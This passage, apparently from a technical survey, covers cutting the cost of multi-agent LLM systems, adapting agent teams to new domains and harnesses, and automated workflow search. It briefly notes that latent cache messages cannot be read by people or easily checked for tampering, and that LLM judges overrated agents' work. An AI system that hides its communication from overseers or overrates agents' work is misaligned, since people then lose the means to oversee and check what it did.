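1. Code gives each link a weight. Some links carry messages within a round, and others carry them from one round to the next.
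2. Code draws several networks at random, using the weights as probabilities, and runs the team on training questions with each network.
3. Links that appear in successful networks gain weight. A penalty favours networks with a simpler structure.
4. Code deletes the links with the lowest weights, and the team uses the remaining network for all later questions.

AgentPrune reduced token use by 28.1% to 72.8% in existing frameworks, including AutoGen. On the exam questions it cost $5.60, while other designs with similar accuracy cost $43.70.

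*AgentDropout* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also removed whole agents and chose which ones separately for each round, so a critic, for example, might take part in the second round but not the first. It used 21.6% fewer input tokens and 18.4% fewer output tokens than the best earlier methods, and scored 1.14 points higher on average. It needed only tens of training questions. Its gain over an ordinary team was 3.0 points with a small model, Llama 3 8B, but only about 1 point with two much larger ones.

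An orchestrator-worker system has fewer links to prune, because each worker is linked only to the orchestrator and deleting that link removes the worker. A fixed network can also lack a link that a new task needs, because training keeps only the links that helped on past questions.

### Running agents only when they are needed

An agent that is waiting for its turn doesn't need the team's full history. In the design that Dubey proposes, code orders the agents by their dependencies and activates them in turn. Active agents read the full shared context, while the others receive a summary about 12% as long. If a share f of the agents is active and the summary is a share α of the full length, the fraction of context tokens saved is:

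(1 − α)(1 − f)

With α = 0.12 and a quarter of the agents active, the saving would be 66%. In Dubey's tests, the average saving was only 27.3%, and performance fell by about 2 points. Savings were smallest on the benchmark with the most parallel work, where fewer agents have to wait.

The paper also contains errors. The abstract reports 34.8% as the largest saving on any benchmark, but the results report it as the average across all four benchmarks for one version of the method. The paper also claims to prove that the chance of an agent starting before its input is ready is no more than 0.3%, but the numbers in the proof give about 20%.

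An orchestrator that creates workers on demand already gets most of the benefit of phased activation, because workers process no input before they are created. Phased activation mainly helps systems that would otherwise run every agent at every step.

### Sending changes instead of whole files

Parakhin proposes reducing repeated copies of shared documents with a method based on how processors keep their memory caches consistent. When an agent edits a shared file, a coordinator marks the other agents' copies as out of date and notifies those agents. Each agent fetches the new version only if it needs the file again.

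In the earlier example, inserting an 8,192-token plan into five agents' prompts at each of 50 steps took 2.05 million tokens. Suppose instead that each agent reads the plan once at the start and again after each of five changes. The agents then read it 30 times in total, which takes 246,000 tokens, or 88% fewer.

Parakhin's simulations, which did not run real agents, measured savings against a system that resends every file at every step. The savings ranged from 95% when a file changed at 5% of steps to 84% when it changed at half of them. Agents that open files by name already avoid most of this resending but could still benefit from the notices. If the online shop's orchestrator renamed the setting for shipping emails, coder B would receive a notice that its copy of the specification was out of date.

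Agents in this scheme still fetch the whole file. Sending only the changed lines would use fewer tokens, and adding them at the end of an agent's history would keep the earlier text in the cache. But after a rename, the agent's context would contain both the old name and the new one, and the agent might use the old one.

### Shorter messages

Agents can also write their messages in a more compact form. CodeAgents, the framework by Yang and colleagues, expresses plans, error reports and role descriptions as pseudocode with typed variables. In the shop's specification, the instruction to save the customer's choice might become:

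`save_setting(name="shipping_emails", type=bool, default=True)`

This short line contains the details that the two coders had to guess. A format with required fields reminds the planner to supply them. But the format may have no field for an unexpected detail, such as how the email function treats unconfirmed addresses, so a handoff still needs room for ordinary text.

Yang and colleagues report that the format used 55% to 87% fewer input tokens and 41% to 70% fewer output tokens than ordinary-language prompts. On the easiest GAIA questions, it reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's costs by 67.4%. The baseline was a framework's default prompt, which they deliberately left untuned, so editing that prompt might produce part of the saving.

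The results were different on VirtualHome, a simulated home in which an agent does household tasks. Input fell from about 10,460 tokens to 5,850, but output rose from 218 to 484. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the saving is 28%, compared with 41% if all tokens cost the same. The success rate rose from 36% to 56%. VirtualHome used a single agent, so none of this saving came from shorter messages between agents.

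### Passing internal states instead of text

When one agent sends another a text message, the sender generates it token by token and the recipient processes it from scratch. In latent communication, the sender instead passes on some of its model's internal numbers, often its KV cache, which stores the results of processing its context.

Liu (2026), in *Beyond tokens*, estimates that choosing one token conveys at most about 17 bits of information, while the internal state behind that choice can hold more than 40,000 bits. The larger figure is raw capacity, and much of it may be useless to the recipient.

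The best-known system is LatentMAS, which Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested with a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver in sequence:

1. The planner reads the question and its role prompt.
2. The planner's model does not pick a token. Code takes the output of its last layer, converts it to the format of an input and feeds it back in. The model repeats this for up to 80 steps.
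3. Code places the planner's KV cache in front of the critic's, so the critic continues from the planner's internal state.
4. The critic and the refiner do the same, and only the solver writes text.

The table shows accuracy, output tokens per question and the time for a whole run, all with the Qwen3 8B model.

| Question set | Single agent | Text team | LatentMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 81.1%, 1,280 tokens, 449 s | 92.3%, 2,324 tokens, 1,739 s | 93.8%, 860 tokens, 543 s |
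| MedQA (medical exams) | 53.0%, 2,098 tokens, 476 s | 75.0%, 4,260 tokens, 1,923 s | 75.3%, 1,555 tokens, 928 s |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 39.9%, 6,435 tokens, 813 s | 43.4%, 17,986 tokens, 5,771 s | 45.5%, 4,571 tokens, 854 s |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 50.0%, 12,891 tokens, 421 s | 53.3%, 38,596 tokens, 2,808 s | 56.7%, 8,953 tokens, 688 s |

Across all nine question sets, LatentMAS was about four times as fast as text teams and generated 70.8% to 83.7% fewer output tokens, depending on the team's structure. The single agent was still faster in every row of the table. The single agent's lower accuracy may partly reflect a cap on each agent's output (2,048 tokens on GSM8K), since a text team of four could write up to four times as much.

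#### Do the agents use what they receive?

In LatentMAS, the solver receives caches containing the other agents' thoughts about a question. If this is why the system works, replacing them with caches from a different question should lower accuracy. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by swapping caches between questions. On GSM8K, the Qwen3 8B team scored 93.68% whether it had the right caches or the wrong ones.

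They repeated the test with three sizes of Qwen3. In all seven combinations of model and question set, any benefit from having the right cache was smaller than 2.8 points, the average gain that Zou and colleagues reported over teams that communicate in text. But the solver still required a plausible cache to perform well. On MedQA, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, while swapping it for another lowered accuracy by only 0.4. The solver could answer these questions by itself, so it gained little from the other agents' reasoning.

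The results were very different when the sender had information that the recipient lacked. The sender read four facts, each linking an invented name to an invented word, and the recipient had to say which name went with a given word. With the cache from this sender, the Qwen3 8B recipient answered every question correctly. With a cache from a sender that had read irrelevant facts, it scored about 24%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The recipient also answered every question correctly when the facts were in its prompt as text, so the experiment shows that a cache can carry facts but not that it carries them better than text.

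An orchestrator's workers usually have information it lacks, so latent communication between them and the orchestrator could be useful. However, these tests used short questions, not coding tasks in which workers read dozens of files.

#### Compatible models and readable records

LatentMAS requires every agent to run the same model, because one model can't use another's cache. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a newer system of the same kind with the same requirement. In both systems, the workers can't run a cheaper model than the orchestrator.

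Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this limit in *Cache-to-Cache* by training a small network to translate one model's cache for another. Their system, C2C, was 2.5 times as fast as text messages on average and 3.1% to 5.4% more accurate on multiple-choice questions. With two very small models, it took 445 milliseconds per question, compared with 1,596 for text and 308 for the recipient alone. But when Cheng and colleagues ran their test with made-up facts on the released version, they found no sign that it transmitted specific facts. C2C may improve the recipient's answers in some more general way.

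Both approaches need access to the models' internals. Liu notes that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, made this practical. A developer who uses Claude or GPT through an ordinary API receives text, so they cannot pass caches between agents.

Caches are also large. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) reports that they become the main communication load when agents pass them on in full. Its compression method keeps only 10% to 20% of cache positions, according to *KVMARK* (2026).

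For long coding jobs, the most serious drawback of latent messages is that people can't read them. If the specification were a block of numbers, the mismatch between the shop's two coders would be hard to trace. LatentMAS has a debug mode that converts internal states to text, but the text is only an interpretation of them. People also can't tell by reading a cache whether someone altered it on the way, and *KVMARK* proposes a watermark to detect such changes. Liu recommends latent messages for closely linked agents when speed matters and users don't need to see the exchange, and text when people have to oversee the work.

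### Scheduling with code

An orchestrator that uses a model to decide which worker runs next makes a model call for each decision. If the dependencies between subtasks are known in advance, ordinary code can choose the next worker without a model call, as the queue in BMW's framework does.

*The Orchestrator Bottleneck* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, describes a scheduler called OrchestRAte. Before any subtask starts, code analyses how the subtasks depend on each other and picks one of three arrangements. It runs the subtasks in sequence if each depends on the one before, and in parallel if they are independent. If they form separate clusters with dependencies inside each, it gives every cluster its own orchestrator. The analysis adds less than 1% to the waiting time.

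Compared with always running subtasks in sequence, OrchestRAte reduced costs by 33% for document processing, 28% for compliance review and 42% for incident triage (sorting reports of technical faults). Quality fell by at most 0.7 points.

Running the same calls in parallel saves time but not tokens, so parallelism alone doesn't explain these savings. Parallel workers may save some tokens because they don't have to read one another's results. But compliance review was mostly sequential and still became 28% cheaper, so part of the saving probably had another source, such as fewer model calls for planning. Fixed parallel scheduling was still the fastest choice for highly parallel work, but Paul and Nandy do not report its cost.

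One suggested rule of thumb is that the overhead of extra layers of orchestrators starts to cancel their benefit once orchestration takes up more than about 15% of a system's tokens. The figure comes from three business workflows and may not apply to coding.

Code can only schedule dependencies that someone has identified. If a coder discovers halfway through building a settings page that the page depends on an unfinished database change, the system needs a way to return to planning.

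### Using cheaper models for workers

Another option is to keep the workers but pay less for each token they use. In October 2025, Anthropic's Catherine Wu announced that Claude Code's Explore worker, which searches a codebase, would run on the small model Haiku 4.5 (quoted in Willison, 2025). Users could also have the larger Sonnet 4.5 write the plans and Haiku carry them out.

Claude Code has since moved to stronger workers. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Explore normally uses the same model as the main agent. If that model is Fable, Explore switches to Opus for most users. Explore also starts without the project's instruction files, which shortens its prompt.

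Opus 5.5 costs half as much as Fable 5.2 for new input and output, but the same for cached input. Switching a worker from Fable to Opus therefore saves much less than half if most of its cost comes from rereading its own history, which is cached.

Using a weaker model as a worker can also reduce accuracy by more than the savings justify. In the VeriMAP tests, a team with cheap workers and no checks scored lower on all five question sets than a single agent using the more expensive model. Searching is a safer job for a cheap model than writing code, because the orchestrator can open the files the worker finds and confirm that they are relevant, although it is harder to notice a file the worker missed.

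### Folding workers into one agent

A developer can also remove the handoffs by giving all the workers' jobs to one agent. Neubig's *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, a post from the time of GPT-4o, describes this as the approach behind OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The post's example of a multi-agent system is CodeR, which has a manager, a bug reproducer, a fault localizer, an editor and a verifier. CodeR's verifier can't search for files because only the fault localizer has the search tools.

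Neubig proposes giving one agent all the tools and prompts. This makes the prompt longer, which costs more and may distract the model. An alternative was to retrieve only the instructions relevant to the task, but how best to do this was still an open question.

Skills are one way to reduce coordination costs. A skill is a set of instructions for one kind of job, such as reviewing code or handling a refund. The agent's prompt contains only a short description of each skill, and the agent loads the full instructions when it needs them. These instructions go at the end of the agent's history, so the cache stays valid.

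Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) recommends merging routers, planners and single-subject workers into one loop with skills. Companies often give each department its own subagent, so the system resembles the organisation chart. One company had about a dozen specialist subagents behind a single customer-service agent, which slowed the agent down and made it hard to keep a consistent style.

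Anthropic advises keeping separate workers in three situations:

- The single agent's performance gets measurably worse as its context fills up.
- Several tasks need to run in parallel, each with a fresh context that the system can discard afterwards.
- The agent has trouble choosing among its tools, or its instructions conflict.

It also describes subagents as effective for verification and for separating permissions. The shop could therefore combine its planner and coders but keep the verifier separate.

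Anthropic reports that a single agent with skills "frequently outperformed" subagent designs in quality, often at lower cost and with less waiting. These comparisons come from its own customers' systems, and it gives few figures, so it is hard to tell how large the gains were or how often merging subagents into one agent failed.

Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, compared teams of three or four GPT-4o mini agents working in sequence with a single call in which the model did all their jobs.

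| Question set | Accuracy, team → one call | Tokens, team → one call | Seconds, team → one call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94% → 92% | 1,407 → 616 | 10.6 → 7.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 100% → 100% | 1,400 → 749 | 7.2 → 3.0 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several articles) | 84% → 88% | 4,359 → 1,816 | 11.7 → 4.6 |

The single call used about half as many tokens and took about half as long, with similar accuracy. The HumanEval scores are weak evidence of accuracy, because Li checked only that the code had valid syntax. The experiment also did not test loading skills on demand, because the prompt contained all the instructions from the start. It mainly shows that several short calls on the same material can be wasteful.

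According to Li, folding a team into one agent can reproduce the team's behaviour only if its agents can work in sequence, share the same history and use the same model. It can't replace agents that must answer independently, argue opposing sides or keep information from one another. Neubig would still use a team when one agent has privileged information or the agents act for different people.

A single agent can also have too many skills to choose from. Li gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini libraries of 5 to 200 artificial skills and asked them to pick the right one for each task. Accuracy was above 90% with up to 20 skills, fell steadily beyond 30 and reached about 20% with 200. Newer models may choose accurately from larger libraries.

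Similar descriptions caused many of the errors. With 20 clearly different skills, the models always chose correctly. When the library had ten skills, each paired with a similar one, such as calculating a sum and calculating an average, accuracy fell by 18% to 30%. Sorting a large library into categories, so that the model picks a category and then a skill, improved the results. A company that replaces each of a dozen departmental subagents with several skills could soon have more than 30 skills, so it would need distinct descriptions and probably categories.

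## Why a system built for one domain needs rework in another

A team of agents that does one job well can do another badly, even if its model is good at both. Much of the team's skill is in its prompts, tools, handoffs and checks, and its developers wrote those for the first job. How much they have to rewrite depends on what changes:

| Change | Example | What can break |
|---|---|---|
| New kind of task | From building website features to analysing company filings | Role prompts, the way the task is split, checking criteria, stopping rules |
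| New tools or data | From one filings database to another | Tool descriptions, handoff formats, checks that read a tool's output |
| New model | From GPT-6 Sol to Claude Opus 5.5 | Wording of prompts, format of tool calls, workarounds for the old model's habits |

Developers who move a system to a new domain may also switch to a newer model, so all three changes can happen at once. If the agent team then does worse, it is hard to tell which change was responsible.

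### From shop features to company filings

Suppose the developers of the online shop's coding agents adapt them for an investment firm. The firm wants to know how revenue and debt changed at 30 retailers over the past year, and why. The evidence is in the annual and quarterly reports the retailers file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

The harness code can stay. It still runs each agent's loop, creates workers, saves files and limits the number of repair rounds. Planning first, working in parallel and then checking also still makes sense. But the developers have to change the tools and almost all the instructions:

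| Part | Shop feature | Company filings |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's job | Find the relevant code and write a specification | List the companies, filings and periods, and define each measure |
| Split | By part of the program | By company |
| Workers | Two coders | Analysts that extract figures, calculate changes and look for causes |
| Tools | Code search, file editor, test runner | Filings database, table reader, calculator |
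| Handoff | Changed files and a note | Each figure with its period, unit and place in the filing |
| Checks | Tests of the running program | Format, arithmetic and sources, plus a judgement of the explanations |
| Stopping rule | Tests pass, or the repair limit is reached | Every figure passes its checks, or the report marks it as doubtful |

Splitting by company suits this task. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Financial Document Processing* (Kulkarni and Kulkarni, 2026) compared four team designs on 10,000 filings. The annual reports among them averaged about 187,000 tokens, so 30 reports would come to about 5.6 million, more than five times what fits in a current model's context window. A worker that reads one retailer's report also has little need for another worker's findings.

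The workers still need shared definitions. Two retailers may end their financial years in different months, such as January and December, or report in different units, such as thousands and millions of dollars. If the planner doesn't specify the period and the unit, the final table will compare figures that don't match. The shop's two coders made the same kind of mistake when they gave one setting two names.

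The coder role has no single equivalent in finance. *FinVeriQA* (2026) describes a team of six agents for company filings, which load filings, calculate figures, label the tone of passages, fetch share prices, draw charts and write the answer. In *FINSKILLOPS* (2026), the orchestrator picks from five analysts (general, quantitative, market, legal and company) and always includes the general one. Developers therefore have to choose whether to divide the work by operation, as in the first system, or by expertise, as in the second.

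### Checking without a test suite

The verifier is the hardest part to move to another domain. A script could test the shop's running program, but code can check only part of the answer for the filings.

The verifier in one of Kulkarni and Kulkarni's designs checked that values had the right format, that they were consistent (for example, that assets equalled liabilities plus equity), and that the filing contained evidence for each one. Suppose a worker copies assets of $120 million, liabilities of $80 million and equity of $40 million from last year's column. The format is right, the sum works and all three numbers are in the filing, so the values could pass every check and still be from the wrong year. A check on the period would catch this, but the developers have to anticipate the mistake, as well as mistakes with units, restated figures and subsidiaries.

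With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, the design with this verifier extracted all 25 required values correctly from 75.8% of filings, at $0.43 per filing. An orchestrator-worker design that repeated only low-confidence extractions did so for 71.8%, at $0.26 per filing. The extra checks helped, but about a quarter of the filings still had at least one error.

Explanations are harder to check than figures, because even a correct number can come from faulty reasoning. In one case from *MBABench* (2026), a test of financial spreadsheets, an agent made a mistake but still got the expected value because the quarterly figures were close together. Comparing the result with the reference answer would have missed the mistake, but a model working from written criteria caught it. Such judgements matched 92% of 408 expert annotations, though writing the criteria and testing the model took a lot of expert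 work.

Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierFinance*, had agents build complete financial models, such as a valuation of a company from its filings. An LLM judge's scores for the results had a correlation with finance professionals' scores of 0.20 when the judge had only a rough guideline and 0.62 when it had detailed criteria written by an expert. Someone without financial training wrote the rough guideline, so part of the improvement may come from the writer's expertise rather than the added detail. Even with the expert's criteria, the judge overrated the agents' work, and a verifier that did this would end the repair loop too early.

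*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that model judges did worse on agents' coding work than in other domains. Judges therefore aren't necessarily worse at finance than at coding, but coding teams can often run tests instead, so they depend less on a judge.

The developers would also have to remeasure how often the verifier catches faults and how often it raises false alarms, this time on filings. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) recommends calibrating judges against human-rated examples and sending a case to an expert when judges disagree strongly. The investment firm would therefore need an analyst to grade a sample of reports before it could trust the verifier.

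### Evidence that new domains need new engineering

*A²FM* (2025), by the OPPO AI Agent Team, states that moving a team of agents to a new domain "typically requires additional prompt or workflow engineering". It cites three papers for this but doesn't measure it. Two of them offer ways to avoid manual engineering. FlowMind has a model write a workflow for each request, and AFlow searches for workflows automatically. These papers show that researchers see manual engineering as a problem, but they don't show how large the problem is.

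The third, *OWL* by Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), describes Workforce, a system designed to need little rework. A general planner splits the request into subtasks, and a coordinator assigns them to workers and manages their results. Only the workers have tools for a particular domain. To adapt the system to a new domain, developers add or replace workers and keep the planner.

Workforce scored 69.7% on GAIA, 2.3 points more than OpenAI's Deep Research. Hu and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model as the planner, which raised its score from 36.4% to 52.7%. GAIA mixes web searches, documents and calculations, so the results show that one team can handle varied questions, but not how well the planner would work after developers replaced its workers for a specialised job. In the filings example, a general planner might fail to define the financial year.

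Microsoft's Magentic-One ran on three benchmarks without changes to its agents, which is further evidence that one team of agents can work across domains. However, all three benchmarks rely heavily on web browsing, so its browser worker was useful on each.

### Teams moved to new tasks unchanged

A more direct test is to build a team for one subject and use it on another. Jang and Kim (2026) did this in *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* with AgentDropout, the method that removes agents and links. Using GPT-oss-20B, they built a team for each of six subjects from 60 training questions, then tested each team, unchanged, on the other five subjects. The table compares each team's average result on those five subjects with that of the teams built for them.

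| Team built for | Its score on the other five subjects | Score of the teams built for them |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 55.8% | 56.3% |
| Detective puzzles | 43.4% | 59.4% |
| Facts from several documents | 58.3% | 57.3% |
| Science | 52.2% | 61.2% |
| Mathematics | 55.8% | 56.2% |
| Commonsense | 11.7% | 54.5% |

Three of the six teams performed almost as well when moved to other subjects. The law team did only slightly worse on other subjects than the teams built for them. Its scores there were lower than the 63.5% it got on legal questions, which is why So and colleagues describe it as doing worse outside law, but those subjects were harder.

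The commonsense team did so badly partly because it had learned from true-or-false questions and sometimes answered "True" to a multiple-choice question. Developers could notice and fix this output-format problem quickly.

To find out which parts of a team were specific to its subject, the researchers replaced either its roles or its connections with those of a team built for another subject. New roles lowered accuracy by an average of 13.0 points, and new connections by 1.2. Some of the new roles were plainly unsuitable, such as a legal text extractor attempting a physics calculation. Connections mattered more for questions that draw on several documents, where changing them lowered accuracy by 5.4 points. Since the filings team also has to combine documents, its developers should test its handoffs as well as its prompts.

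A team can score well in a new domain without working as intended. In some runs, the agents ignored their roles or one another's messages, and the answer was right because a single agent solved the problem. None of these agents used tools, so the results may underestimate the work of moving a team like the shop's.

Rules in code can also fit one set of tasks too closely. In *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026), a harness optimised for sorting text into categories chose its prompt based on the number of categories and the length of their names. On three new sets of texts, it was 6 to 11 points less likely than a simple harness to find the right answer at least once in 64 attempts.

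*AutoRefine* (2026) reports more encouraging results from tests of saved workflows in five business domains, including finance. Workflows from the same domain raised the share of tasks solved by 14.2 percentage points on average, and those from other domains raised it by 7.0, so about half of the benefit carried over. This may be close to the best case, because the benchmark deliberately includes similar workflows in different domains. The paper also reports no repeated runs.

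Changing an agent's tools can affect its success rate even when the task stays the same. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) tested an agent on household tasks with three versions of the tool definitions. In one harness, a model without special training solved 3.3% of tasks with the first version, 16.5% with a slightly changed one and 5.2% with a third. In another harness, the range was only 13.9% to 16.8%, so the effect of changing the tools depends partly on the harness.

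### How much labour a move takes

Very few studies measure the time people spend moving an agent team to a new domain. The closest figures are for evaluation. Krumdick and colleagues report that designing and building a benchmark task took about 27.5 hours for each of their five types of financial model, and that experts needed more than 2.5 hours to grade one result.

*AlphaLab* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of LLM agents that runs computing experiments, and lists what has to change for each new domain. The main code stayed the same for writing fast GPU programs, training language models and forecasting traffic, but each domain needed its own 11 files: nine role prompts, a document of domain knowledge, and a manifest that defines the measures and structure of the experiments. A model can write all of them after examining the data and searching the web.

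AlphaLab also builds its own checks. One agent writes the evaluation code, a second reviews it for mistakes and a third tests it. They usually need 5 to 10 rounds to remove the serious problems. The process can still fail with a weak model. GPT-5.1-mini never implemented the measure for language-model training correctly, so all 33 of its experiments were useless.

All three of AlphaLab's main domains have a numerical measure of success, such as a program's speed. A model could write the filings team's role prompts in the same way, but there is no such measure for whether an explanation of falling revenue is right.

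### A new model in the same harness

Prompts tuned for one model may not suit another, even when the tasks, tools and checks stay the same. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested prompts optimised for one model on chess puzzles with other models. Of 49 combinations of prompt and model, 31 did better than before, 16 did worse and two did not change. The prompt that helped its own model most made five others worse. On a language-reasoning test in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), moving prompts between models lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned for DeepSeek-V3 usually helped two other models as well, but by less.

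Results for whole harnesses vary even more. *Reinforcement Building* (2026), *Harness²* (2026), *HarnessCompass* (2026) and *AutoSaddler* (2026) each report tests of harnesses that were automatically improved for one model and then used with others. The table shows the change from the new model's result in a basic harness.

| Source | Harness built for | New model | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
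| *Reinforcement Building* | Muse-Glimmer-30B | GPT-OSS-120B | −12.2 |
| *Reinforcement Building* | Muse-Glimmer-30B | Gemma-4-31B | +24.5 |
| *Harness²* (coding) | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GLM-5 | +17.3 |
| *Harness²* (coding) | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | +2.6 |
| *HarnessCompass* | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +3.8 |
| *AutoSaddler* | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | +5.6 |

A borrowed harness can improve a model's score without being the best one available. Gemma-4-31B gained 24.5 points from the harness built for another model, but 32.2 from its own.

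In *MemoHarness* (2026), a harness built for GPT-5.3-Codex helped all six other models, by an average of 9.8 points. The test seems to have had only 18 tasks, so the average gain is less than two tasks per model. In *HarnessNet* (2026), a harness for a team of four agents worked about equally well after researchers replaced its small model with two others of similar size.

*VERSE* (2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. It moved ten coding harnesses to a new model and found an average benefit close to zero. Fixes seemed to carry over if they addressed mistakes that many models make, such as wrong quotation marks in commands, but not if they addressed one model's habits.

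Stronger models may also need less help from a harness. In the table, Opus 4.8 gained much less than GLM-5, and Anthropic removed the fixed sprints from its application-building team when it moved to a newer model. Developers who switch models should therefore test whether they can delete old instructions as well as whether they need new ones.

### Models trained for one harness

A harness can also fail with a new model because the model learned to work in a different harness. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect by training two copies of a model on 12,000 successful coding runs each, with the same teacher model and training method. One copy learned from runs in a harness called mini-swe-agent and the other from runs in OpenHands. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks each copy solved.

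| Trained in | Tested in mini-swe-agent | Tested in OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 57.9 | 19.0 |
| OpenHands | 28.0 | 53.5 |

Before this training, the model solved 22.0% of tasks in OpenHands. Training in mini-swe-agent made it much better at fixing software in that harness but slightly worse in OpenHands.

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes three ways a model can become dependent on a particular harness. It can learn one format for tool calls and then make invalid calls when the format changes. It can depend on the order in which the harness arranges the history. It can also rely on prompts from the harness to know when to review its work or stop, and fail to do so in a harness without those prompts.

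Published models can perform much worse outside their original harness. OpenSWE-32B had scored 62.4% in its own, but when Peng and colleagues tested it in two others, it scored 54.9% in mini-swe-agent and 3.6% in Kimi-CLI. Another model, Scale-SWE, produced only malformed tool calls outside its own harness. Li and colleagues paired Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code with their own companies' models because another model might not have suited the harness.

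Training a model in one harness can improve its performance in others. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), a model trained on personal-assistant tasks gained 13.5 points in its training harness and 3.3 and 4.6 points in two others. A better harness can also outweigh a poor fit between model and harness. Peng and colleagues' personal-assistant model solved 59.6% of tasks within three attempts in a simple harness and 73.9% in a stronger one.

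A close fit between model and harness is useful if the developers don't plan to change the harness. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), a model trained with an improved set of tools gained 4.8 points from using them, compared with 2.0 for a model trained without them.

To make a model more portable, developers can train it in many harnesses. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes building small harnesses for this purpose, because the parts of commercial ones are too closely connected to vary one at a time. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such training particularly strengthens the abilities a model needs to keep working when its harness changes. Peng and colleagues' main coding model was trained on runs in both mini-swe-agent and OpenHands and scored above 62% in each. In Kimi-CLI, which it had never used, it scored 45.0%,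 far above OpenSWE-32B but 19 points below its best result.

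## Searching for workflows and training orchestrators

Developers had to rewrite prompts, handoffs and checks by hand to adapt the online shop's agents to company filings. Researchers have tried to automate this work through search and training. A search tries many prompts or workflows on example tasks and keeps the ones that score well, without changing the model. Training updates the model using scored tasks, so that it learns when to call a tool, create a worker or stop.

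### ADAS: a model that programs workflows

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), had a model write complete workflows as Python functions. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Code fills an archive with known designs, such as debate, and their scores.
2. A model called the meta agent reads the archive and writes a new workflow. It then reviews its own design twice, looking for mistakes and for too close a resemblance to earlier designs.
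3. Code runs the workflow on validation questions, a set of scored examples for comparing designs. If the program crashes, the meta agent has up to five attempts to fix it.
4. Code adds the workflow and its score to the archive and returns to step 2.

The function can contain any code, so the search can change the prompts, roles, order of calls and use of tools. A search ran for 25 or 30 rounds and cost about $500 on ARC, a set of visual puzzles, and about $300 on each of four other question sets. Most of the money went on running the candidates, even though they used GPT-3.5, a cheap model.

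On MGSM, school mathematics in several languages, the best workflow scored 53.4%, compared with 39.0% for the best of seven hand-designed methods. Hu and colleagues then tried three workflows from the MGSM search on other question sets, without changing them:

| Question set | Best hand-designed method | Workflows found on MGSM | Workflow found on this set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 43.6 | 64.5 to 69.5 | not searched |
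| GSM-Hard (larger numbers) | 18.0 | 27.6 to 31.2 | not searched |
| DROP (reading) | 65.8 | 70.4 to 71.9 | 79.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 65.9 | 62.4 to 67.0 | 69.6 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 31.6 | 28.6 to 29.9 | 34.6 |

The gains carried over to other mathematics and partly to reading, but not to the exam and science questions. Moving workflows to a new model also gave mixed results. Of three workflows the search found for ARC with GPT-3.5, one scored 48.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 39.3% for the best hand-designed method. The other two scored 38.7% and 39.7%.

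The archive may have hindered the meta agent rather than helping it build on its discoveries. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, varied which earlier designs the meta agent saw during the search. The best workflow averaged 52.2% on four test sets when the meta agent saw every earlier design, and 55.9% when it saw only the seven starting designs. The best starting design scored 49.0%, so the search helped, but mainly by producing many separate attempts and keeping the best one.

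### AFlow: one change at a time

In *AFlow*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024) narrowed the search by fixing the model and its settings and varying only the prompts and the code that connects the model calls. They also supplied ready-made operators, such as voting among several answers or reviewing and revising one.

1. Code runs a blank workflow five times on a fifth of the data and keeps the problems whose scores vary most between runs as the validation set.
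2. Code picks a workflow to improve, either one of the best so far or the blank one.
3. An optimiser model reads the record of earlier changes to that workflow, including which ones helped and which answers were wrong. It then makes one change.
4. Code runs the new workflow five times on the validation set and records whether the change raised the average score.
5. The loop ends after 20 rounds, or earlier if the best scores stop improving.

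In step 2, a workflow with score sᵢ has this probability of selection among n candidates:

P(i) = 0.2 × 1/n + 0.8 × exp(0.4(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(0.4(sⱼ − s_max))

The first term gives every candidate some chance of being selected, and the second favours high scores. If scores are percentages, a workflow five points behind the best has about a seventh of the best one's weight in the second term. The search can therefore return to an older workflow when the latest changes lower the score. In a run on GSM8K, for example, the optimiser added a step that rephrased each problem, but the rephrasing put too much emphasis on discounts, and accuracy fell.

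With GPT-4o mini, AFlow's workflows averaged 80.3% on six question sets, compared with 72.8% for a single call and 76.0% for the best hand-designed method. ADAS averaged 67.2%, below the single call, even though it searched for 30 rounds and AFlow for 20. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports spending about $44 on a 20-round search for its own domain.

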